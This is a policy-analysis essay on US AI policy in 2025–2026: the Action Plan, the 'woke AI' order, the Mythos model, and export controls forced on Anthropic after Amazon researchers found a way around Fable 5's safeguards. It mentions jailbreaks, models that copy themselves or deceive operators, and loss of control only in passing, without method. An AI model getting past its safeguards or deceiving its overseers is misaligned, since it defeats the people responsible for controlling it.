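The Action Plan treats job losses as a possibility, whereas Vance had said that AI would never replace people. It repeats his promise that AI will complement workers, but it also tells the Labor Department to fund retraining for people who lose their jobs to AI and to set up a research hub that would plan for "a range of potential AI impact levels".

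The Labor Department has since published guidance on AI skills and announced about $50 million in grants for rapid retraining, enough to retrain about 10,000 people at $5,000 each. That is a reasonable start if AI displaces few workers, but far too little if Amodei is right about the size of the change.

### What did the plan remove or threaten?

The Action Plan calls for NIST to revise its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide that organizations use to find and reduce the risks of their AI systems. The revision would "eliminate references to misinformation, Diversity, Equity, and Inclusion, and climate change". The plan lists this under free speech, where it also says that government policy should not interfere with expression.

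The framework is voluntary, so it could not censor anyone. Removing a word from it doesn't forbid anything, but it does affect what people look for. A hospital that works through the framework before buying a chatbot will probably check for the problems it lists and may not think of others. The free speech argument also explains only part of the deletion, because a note about data centers' energy use doesn't restrict anyone's opinions.

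In the same list, the Action Plan directs CAISI to test Chinese models for "Chinese Communist Party talking points and censorship". The plan evidently treats falsehoods spread by an AI system as the government's concern when a foreign state is behind them. That distinction is defensible, since the Constitution protects an American's mistaken opinion and a rival government's propaganda is a different matter. But most of the false content that had worried Harris, such as faked pictures, does not come from Beijing.

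No revised framework appears among the AI announcements that NIST was showing in December 2026.

The Action Plan also targeted the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers against deception. The plan called for a review of every FTC investigation begun under Biden, to make sure that none rested on legal theories that "unduly burden AI innovation". It also called for the FTC to change or cancel past orders that did so. In December 2025 the FTC cited the plan when it cancelled a 2024 order against Rytr, a company whose writing assistant could produce detailed customer reviews. The order had barred Rytr from selling a service for generating reviews. Defenders of the change can say that people may use such a tool honestly and that the law should punish whoever posts the fake review. That works when investigators can find the person, but it is harder when one tool lets thousands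 of people post fakes cheaply.

Finally, the Action Plan asked the budget office to steer federal AI money away from states with "burdensome" AI rules. It accepted "prudent laws" but did not explain the difference. In December 2025, the administration began challenging state laws in other ways.

### How does it compare with the Biden order?

| Type of risk | Biden order, 2023 | Action Plan, 2025 |
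|---|---|---|
| Help with weapons or cyberattacks | Developers of the largest models had to report test results to Commerce. Mandatory. | CAISI tests models with developers that agree. Voluntary. |
| Theft of model weights | The same developers had to report how they guarded the weights. Mandatory. | Defense, Homeland Security and CAISI help developers with security. Voluntary. |
| Models that escape human control | The same reports had to cover a model's ability to copy itself. Mandatory. | DARPA, the National Science Foundation and CAISI run a research program. No duty for companies. |
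| Dangerous DNA and RNA orders | Research funders had to make grantees use suppliers that follow a screening framework. Mandatory for grantees. | The same duty, with enforcement in place of attestation. Mandatory for grantees. |
| AI in power, water and other vital services | Officials had to work toward making parts of NIST's framework mandatory. Unfinished. | Homeland Security shares warnings and issues guidance. Voluntary. |
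| Discrimination | Agencies had to manage the risk in their own AI. Mandatory for agencies. | No action. NIST deletes references to diversity, equity and inclusion. |
| False and AI-made content | Commerce had to develop guidance on labels. Voluntary for companies. | NIST deletes references to misinformation. NIST and the Justice Department help courts deal with fake evidence. |
| Job losses | The Labor Department had to write advice for employers. Voluntary. | The Labor Department studies the effects and funds retraining. No duty for employers. |
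| Political slant in models | No action. | Agencies buy only models free of "top-down ideological bias". A condition of sale. |

The row on discrimination overstates the change, because the budget office's April 2025 memorandum still required agencies to test high-impact systems. The bigger loss of protection is outside government. The plan adds no requirements for a private employer whose hiring software rejects older applicants, and a state that tries to regulate such software may lose federal money.

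To assess frontier models, Biden relied on what companies had to report, while Trump's advisers relied on what agencies could find out themselves. The two methods work well together. Government tests are better evidence than a company's own report, since a company has reasons to make its own tests easy. But the reporting duty applied to every developer above the computing threshold, including any that refused to let the government test its model, and such a refusal would have been a reason to worry.

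### The order against "woke AI"

Trump signed three executive orders on the day the plan came out. One speeds up permits and offers financial support for data center projects that need more than 100 megawatts of power or have $500 million from their main sponsor. Another set up a program to sell American chips, models and services abroad as packages. The program had drawn 78 applications by late August 2026, but the Commerce Department had not publicly named a winner.

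The order that concerns risk, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", allows agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles, truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. According to the House committee's summary, a developer can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing certain information about its model, such as evaluation results. In December 2025, the budget office told agencies how to write the principles into their contracts.

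Vance had promised in Paris to keep AI free of bias without saying who would decide what counts as bias. Disclosure partly answers that question, because an official can check whether a company has published its evaluations without deciding whether an answer about abortion or immigration is slanted, and buyers can read the results themselves. The rule is milder than the title suggests, and it resembles the openness Amodei had asked for on catastrophic risk.

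Truth-seeking is harder to check without someone deciding what is true. The order's title also names only one kind of slant, so a company might reasonably expect officials to look harder for left-wing bias than for right-wing bias. The Verge's *Breaking down Trump’s big gift to the AI industry* summed up the suspicion that Trump wants everyone to use AI "as long as he agrees with what it says". The order covers only what the government buys, but it could also affect what ordinary users read, because most developers sell versions of the same model to everyone and adjusting that model would be cheaper than building a separate one for Washington.

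### Who welcomed the plan?

The next day, the White House published a collection of praise for the plan, *Wide Acclaim for President Trump's Visionary AI Action Plan* (2025). It includes statements from Palantir, IBM, the soft drinks industry and an association of oil and gas workers that looked forward to more drilling. The collection shows what different supporters expected from the plan, but not how many people approved of it, because the White House chose which statements to include.

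Meta's Joel Kaplan liked that the plan would create "the right regulatory environment for companies like ours to invest". The Consumer Choice Center, a free-market group, singled out the review of FTC cases. The Business Software Alliance, a trade group, welcomed the larger role for CAISI and NIST in standards and evaluation. Hodan Omaar of the Center for Data Innovation, who had argued against Biden's computing thresholds, thought the plan showed that Trump was serious about beating China.

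Anthropic said it was "encouraged" by the plan's attention to safety testing and security, and noted that many of the recommendations matched its own advice to the White House. It also asked for "appropriate attention to catastrophic risks" and strong export controls, which suggests it was not yet sure it would get either. AI companies have since disagreed about open models, which the plan encourages. According to the Wilson Center, Amodei has repeatedly called them inherently unsafe, while Nvidia and other companies formed an alliance to promote them.

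Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that works on AI risk, warmly welcomed the plan. It found six areas of "forward-thinking policies that increase oversight" and described the research on interpretability, control and robustness as the heart of the plan. That description is generous, since this research accounts for three of the 103 actions. But the emphasis was sensible for an advocate, because officials might be more likely to do the work if they read that they had already promised it.

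### Who objected?

Labor, consumer, environmental and civil rights groups objected to the plan as a whole. More than 90 of them had published a rival "People's AI Action Plan" the day before, arguing that the government should not let the technology industry write its AI policy. Edwards (2025), in *White House unveils sweeping plan to “win” global AI race through deregulation*, reported the complaint that the plan did large technology companies a big favor. The launch event did not help the administration's case, because its hosts were the *All-In* podcast, which Sacks co-hosts, and a forum for technology investors and politicians.

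Supporters answered that the plan includes cheaper computing power for startups and universities, and help for open models, which small companies can use without paying a large company. The American Innovators Network, a lobby for small technology companies, praised the administration for "policies that empower innovation" and for countering China's influence. The plan also calls workers "central" to the policy.

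The answer on startups is only partly convincing. Vance had advised officials to ask whom a rule benefits, and the same question applies to removing rules. Faster permits for giant data centers help the few companies that can afford to build them. The proposed market in computing power would have let startups buy it in small amounts, like other commodities. It had not appeared by August 2026, although Nvidia and six financial institutions had announced plans for private versions. Agencies did give researchers access to more computing power, and more than 600 teams were using the government's shared program.

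The plan's response to workers is weaker still, because it offers them studies and training but no say in how employers use AI. Vance had promised them a seat at the table in major decisions, but none of the plan's 103 actions gives them one.

The plan provided for testing models but not for responding to a bad result, which the administration had to do within a year. In June 2026, after partners of Anthropic reported ways around the safeguards on its newest model, the government restricted foreigners' access to the model through a temporary export control. Whitford and Dress (2026), in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan*, judged that the plan's emphasis on national security now looked prescient, but that the White House had departed from the plan in dealing with the danger and had left the market uncertain. The plan's 103 actions offered companies help with security,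 an invitation to test their models and a promise that releases were their own decision, but gave no hint that the government might cut off their foreign customers.

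## Did the administration keep to the position Vance set out?

The administration kept Vance's opposition to regulation but gave up much of the hands-off practice that went with it. The Action Plan left decisions about releasing a model to its developer, and for about nine months the administration followed that policy. Then Anthropic built a model so good at breaking into computer systems that Vance himself raised the alarm. By the end of June 2026, Trump had invited companies to show the government their strongest models early, and his officials had forced Anthropic to take two models offline and persuaded OpenAI to hold back a third. Trump and Vance still resisted binding rules for the industry into the autumn.

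### A question about a pause

Before the Action Plan came out, Vance had already gone further on AI risk than he did in Paris. In a May 2025 interview for a New York Times podcast, *JD Vance on His Faith and Trump's Most Controversial Policies*, Douthat (2025) asked him whether the US government could take a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know. He added that if the United States paused and China did not, Americans might end up "enslaved to PRC-mediated AI" (People's Republic of China).

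This is a serious objection to the US stopping alone, but not to a pause that both countries agree to and can verify. It also doesn't address the case Douthat had asked about, in which the system getting out of control might well be American and being ahead of China would not help. Still, Vance had not mentioned loss of control in his Paris speech, and three months later he discussed a pause without ruling it out. He had also read the paper by the podcast's previous guest, who was predicting imminent disaster from AI.

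He also raised other dangers that he had not mentioned in Paris. He said people might soon find themselves in a world with "no cybersecurity", where bank accounts were no longer safe. He worried that teenagers would grow attached to chatbots designed to hook them. He was nearly as optimistic about jobs as before, but he no longer said that AI would "never" replace people. He said that new technology disrupts some jobs but more often makes workers more productive, and gave the example of bank tellers, whose jobs survived the cash machine.

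### Alarm over Mythos

None of this changed policy in 2025. Sacks and other advisers pressed Congress to bar states from regulating AI, and Vance carried messages between them and the Trump supporters who opposed the idea, according to SarkariForms' *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*, a repost of a Wall Street Journal report. Congress did not pass the ban, and in December Trump signed his order against state AI laws. In October Sacks had applied Vance's Paris argument to Anthropic, which supported some of those laws, accusing it of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Amodei replied that he agreed with Vance's recent remarks that AI would bring both benefits and harms and that policy should increase the benefits and limit the harms, according to Kahn (2026), *At the heart of Anthropic's clashes with the U.S. government*.

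The administration's relations with Anthropic got worse early in 2026. The Pentagon wanted a contract that let it use Anthropic's models for "any lawful purpose", and Anthropic wanted exceptions for autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. When they could not agree, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models and labeled the company a "supply chain risk", which barred defense contractors from using the models in Pentagon work. The government had never before applied that label to an American business. Anthropic went to court.

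In April Anthropic announced Mythos, a model that can find unknown flaws in software that experts have searched for decades. It can also combine several flaws into a working attack without human help. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic first gave it to 12 American technology and financial firms, then to about 40 more, so that they could repair their systems before criminals found the same flaws.

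Vance became alarmed after a White House briefing and called the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and SpaceX. He warned them that such models could disrupt small-town banks, hospitals and water plants that local governments were not equipped to defend. "We all need to work together on this," he told them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, Marco Rubio and Sean Cairncross were also on the call. TheWrap's *JD Vance Holds AI Wake-Up Call With Tech CEOs* described it as an "ad-hoc AI safety summit". The Journal relied on unnamed people who knew about the call, but their account is close to what Vance had told Douthat a year earlier.

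Sacks also took Mythos seriously. He said on his podcast that when Anthropic scares people, one has to ask whether it is a tactic, but he thought the danger of cyberattacks was "more on the real side", according to PBS's *White House chief of staff to meet with Anthropic CEO*. After the two met on 17 April, the White House said they had discussed balancing innovation and safety, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Meeting Was Productive, White House Says* (2026) reported. Asked about the meeting, Trump said, "I have no idea." The White House was also moving to give federal agencies access to Mythos, weeks after the administration had told them to drop Anthropic's products.

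Vance feared what criminals could do with a powerful tool. He had already acknowledged in Paris, in his story about Lafayette's sword, that weapons can fall into the wrong hands, but he now thought the government should act before such a tool spread.

### An order postponed, then signed

By early May, officials were considering an order that would give the government a formal role in the release of the most advanced models. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the process to the Food and Drug Administration's review of new drugs. Gary Marcus had asked the Senate for much the same thing in 2023. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that opposes heavy intervention in business, objected that the plan would "upend" Trump's pro-growth policy on AI. The White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, wrote that innovators and "not bureaucracy" would drive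 the safe deployment of powerful technologies.

Trump was due to sign the executive order on 21 May but called off the signing that day, while the executives he had invited were traveling to Washington, according to Fortune (2026). Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Elon Musk and Sacks had spoken to him between the previous evening and that morning. Trump said he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Fortune noted that much of his political movement favors regulating AI.

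Four days later Pope Leo published his first encyclical, a letter setting out church teaching, that urged restraint in developing AI. Vance had hoped for something like this. He had told Douthat that the church was equipped to give full moral leadership on AI and the American government was not. He called what he had read of the letter "very profound", according to Political Wire's *Vance Calls Pope Leo's AI Warnings Profound* (2026), and added that moral principles never change but their application does.

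Trump signed a weaker version on 2 June. The May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days with a model, and some in the industry had wanted 14. Trump settled on 30 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and added the Commerce Secretary to the officials who must be consulted.

The full text, White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gives a developer three options, all voluntary:

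1. It can ask the government whether a model in development counts as a "covered frontier model", which depends on a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
2. It can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before sharing it with other trusted partners.
3. It can work with the government to choose those partners, who would use the model early to protect power grids, banks and similar services.

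The 30 days come before the first outside partners get the model, so the public might wait longer, but Trump set no condition for a public release. He also ordered a clearinghouse where agencies and companies would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws, and told the attorney general to prioritize prosecuting people who use AI to break into computers.

The test covers only cyberattacks. A model that gave real help with a biological weapon, or that deceived its operators, would not count as "covered" unless it was also good at hacking. The order is therefore narrower than the Action Plan, which had called for tests for chemical and biological dangers too. Trump did not use the word "safety" in the order. He gave the vice president no role, even though Vance's April call had helped start the process.

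Lawyers at Arnold & Porter saw the executive order as a shift toward hands-on oversight of AI (*New Executive Order Marks a Shift Toward Hands-On AI Oversight*, 2026). Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) expected the agencies to build on CAISI's testing. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), presented the order as a way to strengthen cybersecurity and keep America ahead.

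The order does not contradict what Vance said in Paris. He had opposed restricting AI early, and the order does not restrict companies, because they can decline its invitation. But it newly assumes that the government should see some models before other outsiders do, and nothing in the speech suggested that.

### The June export controls

On 9 June, a week after Trump signed the order, Anthropic released Fable 5, a version of Mythos with safeguards for general use. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington's Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that the next day Amodei called for "mandatory testing by a qualified third party" for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three.

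The government went further than a test, though only against Anthropic. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a way around Fable's safeguards. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned it to White House officials on 11 June during a call about something else, and they referred him to Bessent. Jassy told Bessent he was worried about every company's most advanced models. On 12 June officials told Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department gave it 90 minutes.

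Lutnick's letter arrived just after five that afternoon. Under its terms, Anthropic needed approval before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to anyone abroad or to any foreign national anywhere, and could face criminal penalties if it disobeyed. The company could not check its users' nationality, and the rule applied even to its own foreign employees, so it switched both models off for everyone that night. Herrera and Nolan call this the first time the US government had explicitly limited the release of a frontier model.

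Ten days earlier, Trump had written that nothing in his testing provisions authorized a mandatory "licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. Lutnick got around this by using export law, which is separate. Charlie Bullock of the legal research group LawAI thought the letter was on "very shaky legal ground" because the powers it cites were not designed for models that people use over the internet, and courts have treated published code as protected speech.

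The government had a reasonable argument for acting. Anthropic had said for months that a model like Mythos was too dangerous for the public, and an official told Politico that a company cannot say such things and expect the government to stay out. The argument depends on how much the Amazon researchers had unlocked. More than 100 independent cybersecurity experts signed a letter saying the trick revealed no abilities that other available models lacked, and Anthropic warned that the same standard would stop every company from releasing new models. Many specialists believe people can get around the safeguards of any current model.

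Commerce relaxed the controls on Mythos after two weeks and lifted those on Fable on 30 June, once Anthropic had strengthened its safeguards. Anthropic began working with the government and other companies on a shared way to judge how serious such a flaw is. On 26 June OpenAI announced it was holding back the wide release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

Bessent and Lutnick are the main officials in Herrera and Nolan's account, which does not mention Vance. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that Bessent and Cairncross were at odds that week, with Cairncross complaining that the Treasury had become too involved and Bessent's allies complaining that Cairncross had not shown enough urgency. Vance had brought the companies and the administration together in April, but there is little evidence that he directed what followed.

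### "A bit of a Trojan horse"

Vance's public remarks in September were harder to predict from his conduct in April. Early in the month he told the Christian podcaster Bryce Crawford that there was "some really, really weird spiritual dark energy" around some AI companies, and he mentioned a burial ceremony for a retired model, according to Axios' *Vance sees some "spiritual dark energy" around AI* (2026). He also called it "kind of satanic" to ask AI for marital advice. These remarks were much less optimistic than his Paris speech, but they were about the industry's culture and he proposed no policy with them.

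Then a researcher named Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI "could kill us by the end of the decade". On 12 September Amodei published an essay arguing that companies should slow down because people might lose control of AI. 凤凰网's *万斯谈美国AI新动向* (2026) ("Vance on new developments in American AI") summarizes his three proposals as independent supervision of how companies develop models, regulation of the whole industry and a global agreement. Altman and Musk backed him. Altman wrote that "we could lose control of the future to AI" and that this was unacceptable.

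Vance answered on 14 September, the day Rupar (2026) posted a video clip of his remarks. He said he felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them" and that it seemed to him like "a bit of a Trojan horse". *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (Sunil, 2026) reported that he also said the administration was concerned about AI and wanted to regulate it intelligently, and that he did not think Americans "should be scared of anything".

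Vance repeated the suspicion of large companies and the insistence on American leadership from his Paris speech, but he was milder about regulation. In Paris he had emphasized the harm that rules do. This time he said that AI obviously carries risks and that measures should be prudent and take those risks into account, though he did not name a measure he would accept.

His advice not to be scared is in tension with the April call, in which he described a threat to hospitals and water supplies. An official can reasonably worry about a danger without wanting the public to panic. But the slowdown proposal was mainly about losing control of AI, and Vance did not address that concern. He questioned the motives of those who had raised it, as he had in Paris.

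Trump was blunter on 13 September, when he told reporters in Ireland that whoever wins in AI wins and blamed unspecified "negative forces" for hyping things that would never happen. The next day he called the fear that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", as the Associated Press reported in *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'*. He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT" and boasted that his administration had already stopped people like Amodei from doing bad things.

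These statements are consistent if Trump thinks that extinction is a fantasy and that hacking is a real problem he can handle personally. But he went further than Vance, who left room in Paris for some safety concerns and did not call any risk a hoax. Trump's actions in June are better evidence of policy than the insult is.

Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, attributed Trump's refusal mostly to the rivalry with China and expected no major law or global agreement until after a serious incident. By late September Trump was asking to leave AI "exactly where it is", and Gold (2026), in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety*, contrasted him with Xi Jinping. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for 'Pacing The Frontier'* reported that China had dismissed the US companies' proposal as a "Cold War tactic", which gives some support to Vance's doubt,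 expressed in Rome, that China would join a pause.

### Guardrails, and talks with China

On 4 October, less than three weeks after the "hoax" remark, Trump announced an AI task force called the Super Intelligence Force, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'*. He put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge. Choosing an intelligence chief makes more sense if the main AI risks are spies, hackers and rival states than if they are the biased benefit systems and faked pictures that Harris had described in London.

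In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed*. He did not say which guardrails he had in mind. The condition fits Vance's Paris speech, but accepting guardrails was new. Two months earlier Trump had said that AI needed no guardrail except himself. In the midterm campaign, Democrats had been attacking his refusal to regulate AI, so politics may explain the timing.

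The administration moved further from the speech in its talks with China. In Paris, Vance had warned other governments against depending on authoritarian states for technology and had offered partnership only to countries that accepted American leadership. After Trump's talks with Xi in Beijing in May 2026 and another summit in September, the US government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents, according to Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. Such a channel is useful only if both governments expect accidents, or at least attacks that one of them might wrongly blame on the other.

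Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said afterward that they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. According to the Chinese account, the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front*. Bessent said the leaders had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI. No written statement released after the talks contains that agreement, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

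Biden and Xi had already agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Bessent's version of this idea would cover far more, and it is hard to reconcile with the Pentagon's refusal, earlier in 2026, to write a ban on autonomous weapons into its contract with Anthropic. The Pentagon could answer that existing policy already limits such weapons, as OpenAI's own contract states. But a policy is easier to change than a contract, and an unwritten agreement with Xi is even easier to disregard.

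On 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, and then that "we oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, *Trump warns against robust regulations*). This goes further than Vance's objection in Paris to "excessive" regulation, which left room for a moderate amount. Ten days before Trump's remarks, the United States had taken part in Macron's Paris Call without signing it, although the text creates hardly any new obligations.

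### Were the companies after protection again?

In September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk were asking for binding rules. Musk had spoken to Trump just before Trump shelved the May draft. Vance's description of incumbents demanding regulation fit the 2023 Senate hearing, but it did not fit 2025 well, when OpenAI wanted relief from state laws. By autumn 2026 it was accurate again, and his argument deserves an answer on its merits.

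A version of Vance's suspicion is plausible. If every company slows down together, the leaders keep their lead and spend less defending it. None of them has to offer much at first. TechRadar's *AI companies are 'begging the government to regulate them' says JD Vance* added in its headline that nobody seemed willing to slow the race. One would expect the same of companies that sincerely want a slowdown, because a company that stops alone falls behind. Vance gave the same reason for doubting that the United States could pause.

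In November, Amodei proposed specific rules in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. He asked for outside testing, evaluators inside the companies, a government power to block risky training, and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. Parekh (2026), in *Pacing 2.0, and Who Writes the AI Rules in 2027*, notes that Anthropic already applies a 14-day version to itself. The legal wait would therefore be at least four times as long as the company's own, which counts against the usual complaint that an incumbent wants a law requiring what it already does.

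Such a waiting period also affects the leading companies first, and a startup that writes software with someone else's model would not notice it. Companies just behind the leaders could be hurt if they had to wait too, though they could use the leaders' wait to catch up. Sacks nevertheless called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg*. In April he had looked at how such models work before deciding that Anthropic's warning about Mythos was mostly real. Suspecting regulatory capture is a reason to examine a proposal in the same way, but he seems to have treated it as the conclusion.

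Large companies were also on the other side. Fortune described Zuckerberg as a key figure in the lobbying against the May draft, and Meta is as much an incumbent as Anthropic. Coxon quit his job before warning the public, so it is hard to accuse him of protecting his employer's market share.

### Rules for everyone, or orders to one company

Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the reaction to Mythos as a "fundamental shift" in how the government saw its role. The rival view is that security replaced safety as the government's reason for acting, while its opposition to binding rules did not change. Plenty of evidence supports this second view. The June order is voluntary and covers only hacking. The Justice Department joined a lawsuit by Musk's company xAI against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination, according to Pillsbury, so the administration was still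 fighting state rules while it wrote its own. Trump repeated the opposition to binding rules in November, in stronger terms than Vance had used.

It describes what officials said better than what they did, however. The measures of 2026 had very different legal force:

| Measure | Whom it affected | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| "Supply chain risk" label | Anthropic | Binding on defense contractors |
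| Request not to widen access to Mythos | Anthropic | None |
| Testing before release under the June order | Any developer that agrees | None |
| Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Anthropic | Binding, with criminal penalties |
| Request to delay GPT-5.6 | OpenAI | None |

Both of the binding measures applied to a single company. Trump's officials rejected rules that would apply to every developer and that companies could read in advance, but they were ready to coerce one developer once they were worried or angry. Vance did not suggest this in his speech, where he argued as though a government that makes few rules will also leave companies alone.

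Officials have a decent defense. Nobody had a general rule ready for Mythos, and a law written in 2025 might have required tests for the wrong abilities. Lutnick could also lift his controls after 18 days, while a bad statute can last for decades. The voluntary system had not yet had a chance to work, because agencies had until 1 August to design it and Fable came out in the first week.

A company cannot know what will get its model withdrawn. Anthropic learned on a Friday afternoon that a kind of flaw found in every model was grounds for export controls, and it began helping to write a standard for such flaws only after it had been punished. Vance had warned that heavy regulation would deter people from taking risks with new technology, and a 90-minute deadline could have the same effect.

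Decisions made company by company are also easier to capture than published rules. Kahn reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has become the largest single donor to a fundraising group that supports Trump, and that Anthropic declined to court the White House in this way. OpenAI received a request in June, whereas Anthropic received an order. This difference has a possible innocent explanation, since OpenAI had consulted the administration before previewing its own hacking model, and Amodei had reportedly turned down a request to withdraw Fable voluntarily. But without a published standard, outsiders can't tell whether that or political favoritism explains the difference, and Vance's advice to ask whom a rule benefits is much harder to follow.
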